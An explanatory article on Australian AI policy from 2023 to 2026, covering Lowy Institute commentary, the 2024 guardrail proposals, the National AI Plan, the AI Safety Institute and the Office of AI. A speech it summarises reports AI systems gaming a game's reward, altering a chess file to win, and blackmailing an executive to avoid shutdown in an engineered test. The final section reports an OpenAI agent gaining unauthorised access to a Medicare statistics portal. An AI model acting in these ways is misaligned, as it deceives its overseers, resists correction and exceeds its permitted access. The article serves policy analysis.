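# Lowy Institute commentary on Australia's AI policy and safety institutions

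## The Lowy Institute and the AI consultations of 2023 to mid-2025

The Lowy Institute is a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. Its chairman, the businessman Sir Frank Lowy, founded it in 2003. It is a non-profit company with charitable purposes and describes itself as independent and non-partisan. The New Daily (2019) reported that others considered it centre-right and thought it favoured the alliance with the United States, a reputation relevant to discussions of Australia's dependence on American technology.

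The Interpreter is the Lowy Institute's daily online magazine, which had more than 18.8 million unique page views between 2021 and 2026 by the institute's own count. Its editors take pitches from outside analysts for opinion pieces of up to 850 words. They require the work to be the contributor's own and reserve the right to choose the headline. An article therefore expresses its contributor's view, though the headline may not. Melinda Rankin and Miah Hammond-Errey, who wrote about AI regulation there in 2023 and 2024, both worked outside the institute.

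### From the discussion paper to the interim response

The policy process behind their articles began on 1 June 2023, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the discussion paper *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The department wanted to know whether Australia needed further rules and whether it should ban some high-risk uses outright, according to a summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2023). Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, called the safe use of AI "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with", as another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills (2023), reported.

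The department suggested regulating in proportion to risk and described high-risk AI as AI with "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" impacts. Its two examples were surgical robots and self-driving cars. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, argued in its *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) that this approach would not aim controls at the particular risks of each application. It also argued that the department had overlooked the new dangers to public safety from frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

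Rankin, a research fellow at the University of Queensland who also worked at KPMG, took up the question in about July 2023 in an article for The Interpreter on the European Union's draft AI Act. The draft had three tiers: banned uses, high-risk uses that carried legal duties, and the great majority of systems, which carried none. She suggested that Australia could adopt something similar and prohibit social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. She thought clear categories would help businesses as well as consumers. The article mostly describes the European draft, and she did not work through how its tiers would fit Australian law.

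The Australian Government published its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) on 17 January 2024. It reported that almost all submitters wanted action, and that most thought voluntary promises from companies were not enough where a system could cause harm. Industry groups preferred amending or clarifying existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. The government accepted that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm, and agreed to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. It also acknowledged the gap that the Gradient Institute had pointed out, and said it would need to consider specific duties for frontier and general-purpose models, because overseas developers make models that are used in Australian products.

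None of this was binding yet. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic listed the immediate steps as a voluntary safety standard, work with industry on labelling AI-generated material, and an expert group to advise on the guardrails.

### The proposals of September 2024

On 5 September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published detailed proposals in a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The department's main criticism was that existing law mostly applies after harm has happened, and mostly to the business using an AI system. It proposed duties that would apply before any harm occurred, both to developers, who design, build, train or adapt AI, and to deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service.

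A system could count as high-risk in two ways. One was through its intended or foreseeable use. An organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- (a) a person's human rights;
- (b) a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- (c) a person's legal position, or something of similar weight;
- (d) groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) the economy, society, environment or rule of law.

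Under principle (f), the organisation then had to weigh how severe and extensive those harms would be. The department set no score or cut-off. It preferred principles to a fixed list of uses like the EU's because a list can cover harmless applications, but it asked respondents whether they would find a list clearer.

One of the department's examples was software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job. Principle (a) applies because the software may discriminate by sex or race; Amazon had already abandoned a hiring program that favoured men. Principle (c) applies because it can keep someone from getting a job, and (d) applies if its errors mainly affect one group. Under (f), the organisation would consider how many applicants the software screens, how likely errors are, and how well any safeguards work. The department concluded that the CV scanner would be high-risk, but thought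 that software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be.

Many real products fall between those two. If the software only ranks the CVs and a recruiter reads all of them, the employer could argue that the recruiter is an effective safeguard under (f). The principles alone do not settle how much human reading would be enough.

For a system on the high-risk side of the line, ten guardrails would apply. The department sketched how developers and deployers would share them, and for the CV scanner the division would look roughly like this:

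| Guardrail | Software developer | Employer using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish its compliance strategy and who is responsible | Publish who oversees the tool in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify risks such as sex bias and reduce them | Follow the instructions; manage risks in its own hiring |
| 3. Data governance | Check and secure the training data, and record its origin | Do the same for any hiring records it adds |
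| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test before sale, for example across social groups | Watch for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Make the tool intelligible and open to intervention | Train recruiters to judge its output |
| 6. Informing people | Build in labelling for any AI-generated content | Tell applicants that AI informs the decision |
| 7. Challenge | No separate duty | Give rejected applicants a way to complain |
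| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explain the tool's data sources and limits | Report failures to the developer |
| 9. Records | Document design, data and tests | Document how it uses the tool |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before deployment | Possibly reassess after retraining the tool |

Much depends on who carries out the assessment under the tenth guardrail, and the department left open whether that would be the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator. Some submitters to the 2023 consultation had already warned that companies assessing themselves would underestimate risk, a concern that applies directly to a vendor certifying its own hiring software.

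The high-risk category also covered general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes, regardless of their known uses. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent. Developers would have to test these models for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a very large model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

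The proposals are not quite consistent about which models this means. In one passage the department confined the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models; in another it proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, as Canada's draft law would have done. The second definition is much broader and takes in many small models that pose little danger. The department also asked about narrower tests, including a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS, a measure of the computation used to train a model. The EU's approach falls between the two definitions, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

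How far the guardrails would reach also depended on the kind of law that carried them. The department set out three options:

1. Parliament and regulators could write the guardrails into existing laws, sector by sector. This would use rules that businesses already know. But duties that apply before a product reaches the market would be possible only where the existing law allows them, as it does for therapeutic goods.
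2. Parliament could pass a framework law that defined high-risk AI and the guardrails once. Those definitions would have no force until other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would do the enforcing, with their existing powers.
3. Parliament could pass an AI Act with its own duties, penalties and independent regulator, and exempt sectors that already had equivalent rules.

The department did not name a preferred option, but its analysis favours an AI Act for anyone mainly concerned with developers. It warned that the duties in a framework law might not reach developers at all, and said that an AI Act would cover them. For the CV scanner, amending existing laws would probably give rejected applicants better remedies against the employer without obliging the software company to test its product before selling it. An AI Act would risk duplicating existing rules, and finding or building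 a regulator would take time and money.

The government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day, also with ten guardrails. Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024), in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, described them as very similar to the mandatory set but open to any organisation at any level of risk. The clearest difference is the tenth, which asks organisations to engage with the people their systems affect rather than undergo a conformity assessment. The department hoped businesses would use the standard to prepare for the law.

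There was reason to doubt that they would do so unprompted. A government-backed survey released with the two documents, and quoted by the law firm Allens (2024), found that 78 per cent of organisations believed their AI systems matched Australia's ethics principles, but only 29 per cent had put the necessary practices in place.

*Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the consultation ran for four weeks to 4 October and that the department had published 275 submissions by 17 October. The guardrails never became law, and the government dropped them in the National AI Plan of December 2025.

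### Hammond-Errey's column

Hammond-Errey, the founding chief executive of Strat Futures, responded in The Interpreter the week after the proposals came out. She wrote that Australia "is seen as lagging on the issue globally" while other jurisdictions moved fast. She pointed to the EU's AI Act, California's bill SB 1047, and the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore had set up. The institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

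She also cited survey findings that 64 per cent of Australians said AI made them nervous and 80 per cent thought managing its risks was a global priority. These figures show public support for government action but not whether that action should be an AI Act, a voluntary standard or a testing body, and Hammond-Errey did not claim otherwise. She gave equal space to the opposite worry, that Australia would fall behind economically if its companies could not build and adopt AI.

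Her case for an Australian institute was tentative, and she introduced it with "perhaps" both times. She suggested that an institute might spot problems that cut across the remits of existing regulators, and that it might give Australia a way to work with other countries and build trust at home. She quoted Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, on what Australia could bring to such work: strong public institutions, a record of standing up to technology companies, and diplomatic experience on nuclear weapons and pandemics. She did not say what powers the institute should have, what it should cost, or whether it should come before the guardrails or alongside them. She gave the guardrails a single sentence. Her survey of other countries weakens the charge that Australia is lagging, since she noted that France, Germany, Italy and South Korea had no institute either.

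Several of her points of comparison soon changed. SB 1047 would have required developers of advanced models to adopt safety procedures, including a means of shutting a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and a year later signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after what the Australian blog hey.paris called a gutting.

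Some of the department's foreign models did not last either. Canada's AI bill, the model for the AI Act option, lapsed in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI the same month. The EU kept its Act and South Korea passed one of its own, so Australia still trailed some jurisdictions, but by 2025 it was much harder to argue that the world was moving quickly and leaving Australia behind.

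The Interpreter seems to have published little on these consultations. Only Rankin's and Hammond-Errey's articles clearly bear on them, and neither writer examined the test for high-risk AI or the three legislative options. This may be partly because the government left security out of the 2023 discussion paper and in 2024 proposed to treat defence uses separately, which gave a foreign policy magazine less to write about.

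### The Seoul commitment

The argument for an institute returned in April 2025, in a much less tentative form, in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. Greg Sadler, chief executive of the charity Good Ancestors Policy, wrote *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), which also ran in Open Forum as *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*. He said that Australia had committed itself under the Seoul Declaration to creating an institute, and that it was the only signatory yet to meet its commitments.

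Leaders of ten countries and the EU had agreed to that declaration at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Its text, reproduced in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is looser than Sadler's account of it. In paragraph 4, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by participants to create or expand "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". The declaration sets no deadline, and no signatory promises to found an institute. In an annexed statement, the leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

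Others read the commitment as one about the network. The UK government's press release from the day of signing, *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes*, presented the agreement as a promise to work together to launch the network. The University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute (2025) likewise described Australia's 2024 commitment as a commitment to join the network, when it welcomed the government's November 2025 decision to found an institute.

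The claim that Australia stood alone is also doubtful. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 and France announced one early in 2025, but Germany and Italy appear to have had no dedicated institute when Sadler wrote. They could have met the declaration's terms through a research programme or supervisory body instead. But if that is enough for Germany, it is hard to see why existing Australian agencies could not count too.

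Sadler's practical argument is better than his legal one. With Washington deregulating, he reasoned, American laboratories were less likely to address dangers such as cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of control at the source, and a country that relied on others for its testing might have that dependence used against it in negotiations. He also thought an institute would be politically safer than an AI Act. In March 2025 an American industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk models, and an institute that tested models without regulating them would give it less reason to object. When Husic left the portfolio on 12 May 2025, after the federal election, neither the guardrails nor an institute was in place.

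## The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute, late 2025 to early July 2026

Senator Tim Ayres succeeded Husic in May 2025 and inherited the proposed guardrails. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, made the case for dropping them in its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. According to the text of its draft recommendations on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025), the Commission wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, when governments could not adapt existing frameworks well enough and technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tool someone uses, were not feasible. It asked the government to pause work on the guardrails until the review of gaps in existing law was finished.

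The Commission was mainly worried about duplication. As Allens explained in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), the Commission objected that the guardrails did not separate high-risk uses that existing law already handled adequately from those it did not. That is a fair criticism of the 2024 test, which was based on how much harm a system could do, not on who already regulated it. The department's AI Act option would have partly addressed this by exempting sectors with equivalent rules.

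The Law Council of Australia, in its response to *Harnessing data and digital technology*, supported the review of gaps and preferred changes to existing laws over a comprehensive AI Act. But it opposed the pause on the guardrails, because the technology was moving quickly and businesses across the economy were taking it up.

The government announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, and released the National AI Plan a week later. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the abandonment of the guardrails "a major reversal". It went further than the Commission's proposal, which was to pause until the reviews were complete, and several reviews were still running. The Commission's final report came out on 19 December, too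 late to influence the plan, and again treated AI-specific regulation as a last resort, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*.

### What replaced the guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. The last three of its nine actions concern safety. Agencies and regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, under laws that are mostly technology-neutral. The government promises targeted new laws where it finds a need. Defence, intelligence and law enforcement have separate arrangements.

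How well this works depends on the field. The Treasury had already reviewed consumer law and concluded that it protects buyers of AI products as it does buyers of anything else, with only minor points to clarify. The health department was still reviewing its legislation, and the Attorney-General was preparing changes to the Privacy Act. The government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let AI developers copy protected works without permission, but it was still consulting on other copyright changes. Businesses in general had voluntary guidance, including six recommended practices for adopting AI and advice on labelling AI-generated content.

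The guardrails would have required the developer of the CV scanner in the 2024 proposals to test it for sex bias before selling it. Under the plan, the developer can skip the test unless customers insist on one. Discrimination law still applies to an employer who uses the scanner, but a rejected applicant has to suspect the software and complain afterwards. The department had identified this weakness in existing law in 2024.

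### Ayres's speech

Ayres launched the plan at the Lowy Institute on Tuesday 2 December 2025. The institute's event podcast, *Senator Tim Ayres on the Australian Government's National AI Plan*, gives the date as 3 December, which is probably a mistake. The University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025) is dated 2 December and describes the plan as just released, and an article in The Interpreter that week also placed the speech on the Tuesday.

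Most of Ayres's *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute* was about industry. He recalled his 25 years as a manufacturing union official and presented AI as a way to rebuild industrial capability that Australia had lost. He expected criticism for not building the plan around a single AI Act, but said Australia already had robust laws on privacy, intellectual property, workplace safety and consumer protection, and that "those laws apply to AI right now". He argued that a catch-all law risked "doubling up on rules" and making regulators less effective and less accountable. He added that because the technology was changing daily, a "set and forget" approach was not guaranteed to keep people safe.

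The first claim is true but doesn't resolve the dispute. Critics of the plan mostly accept that existing laws cover AI, but they doubt that those laws reach the right companies early enough. The worry about duplication is stronger, particularly in fields such as medical devices that already have a specialist regulator. The "set and forget" argument is the weakest, because the 2024 proposals rested on broad principles and Parliament could have amended an AI Act like any other. The older laws that Ayres relied on can also become outdated, which is why the government was reviewing so many of them.

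Some outside experts agreed with Ayres. In comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed an approach that looks for gaps in the law before filling them. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, said it is hard to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software, a difficulty Ayres had not mentioned. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney was more doubtful, arguing that existing laws had failed to protect the news media when advertising revenue moved to overseas platforms, so it was unclear how well they would work when stretched further.

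### The reply in The Interpreter

Ian Gribble criticised the policy in the Lowy Institute's magazine within days of Minister Ayres launching it at the institute, under the headline *Australia bets on old laws to manage new AI risks*. Gribble was an outside contributor, and the institute lists him as an independent strategic adviser in Canberra with more than five decades in defence, government and information technology.

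Gribble called the speech "polished, principled and politically coherent", but thought relying on legacy legislation was "a structural gamble", mainly because some risks involve privacy, competition, employment law, national security and democratic integrity at once, and Ayres had not explained how Australia would manage them. He expected problems to appear first in the workplace, through surveillance, rostering and automated management.

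Suppose, for example, that a rostering program tracks employees' movements, predicts who is likely to resign and gives those people fewer shifts. Privacy law may cover the tracking, employment law may cover the shifts, and discrimination law may cover the predictions if they mainly affect one group. Each regulator could look at its own part and find nothing serious enough to pursue. Ayres said the AI Safety Institute would advise across government, and under the plan it is to share information so that regulators can act together. That should help them notice such a program, but it does not settle which regulator acts, or what happens if none has the power to.

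Gribble also argued that light regulation would help Australia build capability now "at the cost of potential regulatory upheaval later". He feared that late rules would disrupt businesses that had already built their systems, whereas Ayres feared that early rules would become obsolete. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, connected the problem to technology scholar David Collingridge's observation that regulation is easy to change before anyone can foresee the need but hard to change once the need is obvious. This gives governments a reason to prepare early, but it also makes early rules more likely to target the wrong things. Pressure for new law returned quickly, and by mid-July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was promising to legislate. However, the Jakarta Post's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI* (2026) mentions data centres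 and copyright, not the cross-cutting harms that worried Gribble.

Gribble unfairly wrote that the minister, Ayres, had said nothing about dependence on foreign computing power, models or safety standards. Ayres had described the contest between the United States and China over AI, computing power and supply chains, and had said that adopting AI should strengthen Australian autonomy. But he did not say how Australia would become less dependent on foreign models, so that part of Gribble's complaint holds. Gribble ended by calling for sovereign AI, meaning AI that Australia could keep using and controlling without foreign consent. That might reduce the dependence, but a rostering program could still lack a clearly responsible regulator even if it were Australian.

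### Were other countries accelerating?

Gribble warned that Australia was deferring regulation while the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore "accelerate theirs", and risked having to live with frameworks written elsewhere. The article's standfirst was stronger, describing other countries as "racing ahead with purpose-built AI regulation". The Royal Australian Air Force included the article on a professional reading list, with a summary that said "Other nations are moving faster".

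This was mostly wrong for the countries he named. President Trump was deregulating and, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser described, trying to stop the states from regulating private uses of AI. California's SB 53 was a narrow counterexample. Britain had no comprehensive AI law and relied on its institute's technical work, and Singapore had no general AI Act.

The EU did have one, but was moving to delay part of it. On 19 November 2025, about two weeks before Gribble's article, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the delay had become law and that the duties were now due to start in December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's bans on certain uses already applied.

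Gribble could have found better examples nearer Australia. Bello y Villarino and Fraser pointed to new AI laws in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which mainly let those governments intervene when they see a need. These laws are generally lighter than the EU's, but they also count against the Productivity Commission's view that the EU was an outlier and that similar efforts were stalling. Other countries also lacked an AI Act, but several economies comparable to Australia's had decided they wanted one.

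Bello y Villarino and Fraser made a more detailed case than Gribble against relying on existing laws, and their case does not depend on what other countries do. They argued that AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, and that it can be hard to tell why a system did what it did. This makes it difficult to assign responsibility under laws that depend on who caused a harm or who was careless. Australian courts had decided almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law, so businesses could not be sure what the existing rules required. Ayres could reasonably say that these laws already applied to AI, but in many cases nobody yet knew how they applied.

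### The AI Safety Institute

The plan's main new safety measure was the institute that Hammond-Errey had tentatively suggested in The Interpreter in 2024. Ayres said in his speech that it would receive A$29.9 million and open early in 2026. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and Australia's AI Safety Institute, on its *About us* page, lists three goals:

- to analyse and test new AI models and applications;
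- to support regulators and agencies in responding to emerging risks and harms;
- to shape safe AI development, deployment and international governance in Australia's interests.

The plan divides this work into "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses it. A model's ability to help write malicious code is an upstream risk, and a scam that uses the code is a downstream harm. The institute tests and researches upstream risks itself. It advises on downstream harms, and other agencies decide what to do about them.

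The institute has no enforcement powers. A central objection in a critique carried by Startup Daily in December 2025 was that it could only guide and advise. It works with frontier AI companies under memorandums of understanding, so its access to their models presumably depends on their cooperation. It also sits within the department responsible for promoting AI investment and adoption, which complicates the government's promise of "independent advice" to regulators. An advisory body can still be useful, and Sadler had argued in 2025 that testing without regulating would provoke less American opposition. But if the institute found a dangerous model, it would have to persuade a regulator to act, and that regulator would need a law that covered the case.

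The AI Safety Institute took some months to get going. Bello y Villarino and Fraser reported in early March 2026 that it was still recruiting and that the government had dropped a separate proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. In April the department held information sessions for unions, industry and community groups, and in May it signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes.

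Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, gave a fuller account in his *AI Safety Forum* speech in Sydney in July 2026. He said the government was building "a national testing capability", not a think tank. Kate Conroy led the institute, and her team included former staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but he did not name the models or report any results. Australia had also contributed to joint exercises with other countries on how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

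To explain why testing mattered, Charlton described models that had behaved in ways their developers did not intend. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. More recently, a model that was losing to a strong chess program altered the file that stored the positions of the pieces. In a simulated company, a model that learned of a plan to shut it down blackmailed the executive responsible in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton stressed that researchers had deliberately engineered the blackmail test. Such results show what a model can do under particular conditions but provide little evidence of how often it would behave that way in ordinary use.

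Charlton described two research projects. With the Gradient Institute, the AI Safety Institute is studying what happens when many AI agents deal with one another, for example when different companies' agents negotiate contracts and arrange deliveries. A false or malicious instruction could spread from one agent to the next, and he said that harm could arise "even when no single organisation has done anything wrong". This is awkward for a policy that relies on existing laws, because most of them work by holding someone responsible. The second project, led by the national science agency CSIRO, concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers are looking for ways for people to check the work of very capable systems at scale, and Charlton expected results later in 2026.

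Charlton defended the government's approach to regulation as "not fewer rules" but "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". That is plausible where the law is clear, since a consumer regulator can pursue a misleading chatbot without waiting for an AI Act. But if the law is unclear, a regulator may have to spend years in court finding out whether it has the power to act.

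He also compared AI with aviation: "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification." He wanted unaligned systems kept out of critical infrastructure in the same way. But certification works because it is compulsory and a regulator can ground an aircraft that lacks it. The closest equivalent in Australian AI policy was the conformity assessment in the tenth guardrail, which the government had dropped seven months earlier. The institute Charlton was describing could test systems and warn about them, but it could not keep them out of critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

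In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Kimberlee Weatherall (2026), a law professor at the University of Sydney, welcomed the institute but questioned its resources. She gave its budget as A$29.4 million over four years, slightly less than Ayres's figure, and compared this with about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review, A$50 million over five years in Canada and A$11 million a year in Singapore. Australia's budget comes to a little over A$7 million a year, not far behind Canada's A$10 million, but Britain's is far larger. Her other comparison, with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, is less informative, because testing a model costs far less than building one.

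The budget looks small mainly because the government expects the institute to test frontier models, monitor harms across the economy, advise every regulator and represent Australia abroad. Weatherall reported strong support at the forum for a significantly larger budget. She also wanted measures that a testing body could not provide, including a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take steps to prevent harm to their users.

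### The Lowy Institute Poll

Charlton told the forum that public trust in AI was low and that a lack of it was the greatest threat to Australia's success with the technology. The Lowy Institute's annual poll supports his first point. The Lowy Institute (2024) first asked about AI in a survey of 2,028 adults between 4 and 17 March 2024. In the *Lowy Institute Poll 2026*, Lyons-Jones (2026) reported how 2,013 adults answered the same question between 2 and 15 March 2026. Interviewers first noted that AI was becoming increasingly widespread. The question then began "Weighing up the potential benefits and risks of AI" and asked which were greater for society (Lowy Institute, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

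| Answer | March 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential risks outweigh potential benefits | 52% | 64% |
| Potential benefits outweigh potential risks | 45% | 34% |

The 12-point rise is much too large to be chance, since the margin of error was about 2.2 percentage points in each year. In 2024, 55 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 thought the benefits were greater, against 36 per cent of those aged 60 and over. Lyons-Jones found that concern rose across age groups, education levels and incomes. Some of the rise may reflect a generally darker mood, since the 2026 poll also recorded its highest economic pessimism ever and began two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

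The Lowy Institute did not ask about regulation in its poll. People who think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits might want an AI Act, tougher enforcement of existing laws or less AI in public services, and people who think the benefits are greater might still want strict rules. The poll also can't show what people thought of the AI Safety Institute, which had barely begun work when the interviews took place.

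## The Office of AI and the OpenAI breach, July to December 2026

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese moved the coordination of AI policy into his own department. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, he established an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) and promised to legislate a set of Australian Standards for AI. Until then, he said, the government had worked "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The office would coordinate the design of the standards and bring together other ministers' work on copyright, schools, jobs and energy.

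Albanese was also settling an argument within the Labor Party. Middleton (2026) reported in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that some in the party wanted to minimise regulation and offer legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies, while others were inclined to "put the whole thing in a box". SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had said its investment would depend on certainty about copyright. Albanese replied that clear national rules would make Australia more attractive to investors.

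### What the standards would cover

Most of the detail concerned data centres. The government had published expectations for large ones in March 2026, and the standards would make such rules compulsory. A company running a large data centre would have to:

- underwrite new power supply, and put at least as much energy into the grid as it takes out;
- pay its full share of connecting to the grid, and pay for any extra water infrastructure;
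- cut its power use when the grid needs it, and use as little water as possible;
- follow rules about where it can build.

Albanese said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including over the price. He called anything less "theft". He did not say how artists would exercise that control, or how an Australian law would apply to companies that train their models overseas. The Attorney-General was still consulting on copyright and protections for artists.

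The July standards contained almost nothing about the behaviour of AI systems. In a media release with the same title as the speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, the government described a framework for "large data centres and AI training". Albanese said he did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment. The following week, a separate group of ministers announced safety priorities, which Fraser (2026) listed as a digital duty of care, more privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and a framework for automated decisions in government.

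The July standards would therefore add no duties for the developer of the CV scanner or for an employer using it. The Legal 500, a directory of law firms, reported after the speech that no existing Australian legislation expressly required human oversight of AI systems or audits of them. From 10 December 2026, however, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use software and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. New South Wales had also passed a law requiring businesses to ensure that digital systems for allocating work do not endanger workers' health and safety, which partly addresses the rostering problem that worried Ian Gribble in The Interpreter in 2025.

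*Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, called the announcement "a significant policy pivot". That is fair for data centres, where the government had moved from expectations to law, but the National AI Plan's approach to harms caused by AI systems was still in place. In Capital Brief's *A data centre plan is not an Australian AI strategy*, an outside contributor complained that the technology sector had been waiting more than three years for clear rules and got "announcements without answers".

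### Evidence before trust

*The Prime Minister has opened the right AI debate*, published by the Lowy Institute in The Interpreter, welcomed Albanese's defence of artists but said the standards should also cover AI systems, particularly those used in government decisions, workplaces, health, justice, defence and critical infrastructure. It did not propose banning these systems, and said the question was "what evidence should be required before they are trusted".

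The writer also objected to organisations that put a person somewhere in the process and call it human oversight. In the writer's view, an overseer must understand the system well enough to question it, have the authority to reject its recommendation, and remain accountable for the final decision.

These conditions are more useful than a general call for oversight. Suppose a recruiter receives the CV scanner's ranking of 400 applicants. She has no basis for questioning the ranking if she does not know what it rewards, and little real authority to reject it if her manager expects her to interview the top ten. The 2024 principles did not settle how much human involvement would make such a tool safe, and the writer's conditions partly answer that question.

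Knowledge and authority may still not be enough. A recruiter who has both will probably accept the ranking if she has only one afternoon to check it. Her employer could also hold her accountable for a fault that only the developer was in a position to find. Somebody also has to decide what counts as adequate evidence, and the July standards had no equivalent of the conformity assessment proposed in 2024.

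Human oversight of this kind also suits software that recommends a decision and waits for approval. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, which completes a task in many steps without seeking approval for each.

### Kumar on capability

Vikas Kumar focused more on what Australia should be good at. In *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race*, which The Interpreter also published after the speech, he argued that middle powers succeed by "becoming indispensable in selected areas", citing Taiwan's advanced chips and Singapore's investment in governance and skills. Australia has strong universities, critical minerals, renewable energy potential and trusted regional relationships. Kumar thought the main task was to connect these assets, and called the Office of AI an important step "but only one step".

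Indispensability is hard to achieve. Taiwan has it because few others can make the most advanced chips. Many countries can host data centres, so a company that disliked Australia's conditions could build elsewhere. Critical minerals look like a better candidate, but a strategy built on them would have little to do with regulating AI. Kumar's first article gives a government a reason to be selective but doesn't settle which areas it should choose.

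His second article, *Australia's AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, followed on 8 October. It responded to an accord that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and xAI had signed at a White House meeting around the end of September. They voluntarily committed their companies to stronger internal controls, independent evaluation and oversight of powerful AI systems. Kumar acknowledged that the accord was not legislation and that its effectiveness "remains to be tested", but he took it as a sign that institutions were now changing almost as fast as the technology.

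The accord is weak evidence for that. Companies can sign or abandon a voluntary promise within about a day, whereas a regulator needs staff, legal powers and access to models. Most submitters to Australia's 2023 consultation had already judged such promises too weak for risky systems.

Kumar's practical advice was to judge a policy by the capabilities it leaves behind. He asked whether it would:

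1. improve the government's technical expertise;
2. strengthen relationships between regulators, universities, infrastructure providers and technology companies;
3. make new systems easier to evaluate;
4. create infrastructure that can take the next generation of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI needs;
5. build enough public trust for people to accept beneficial uses.

The policies do differ on the third question. The AI Safety Institute does well on it, but less well while its access to models depends on companies' goodwill. A legal duty to allow evaluation would do better. The data centre rules do nothing for evaluation but could help with the fourth question.

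Kumar's questions are less helpful when they conflict. Closer relationships with technology companies may improve a regulator's expertise but damage public trust in its independence, and Kumar did not say which should count for more. The questions also do not settle how strict a rule should be. He warned that rigid rules could tie institutions to one generation of technology, but the 2024 guardrails rested on broad principles and might have passed his test.

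The second article is also in some tension with the first. In it, Kumar said that Australia cannot know whether the next bottleneck will be compute, electricity, skills, access to models or public acceptance. If so, concentrating on a few areas is risky, and preparing for all of them gives up much of the saving that made selectivity attractive. His questions are most useful as a checklist for a policy a government already has in mind.

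### The breach of the Medicare portal

The incident that changed Albanese's plans happened before he gave his speech. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle individual claims. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

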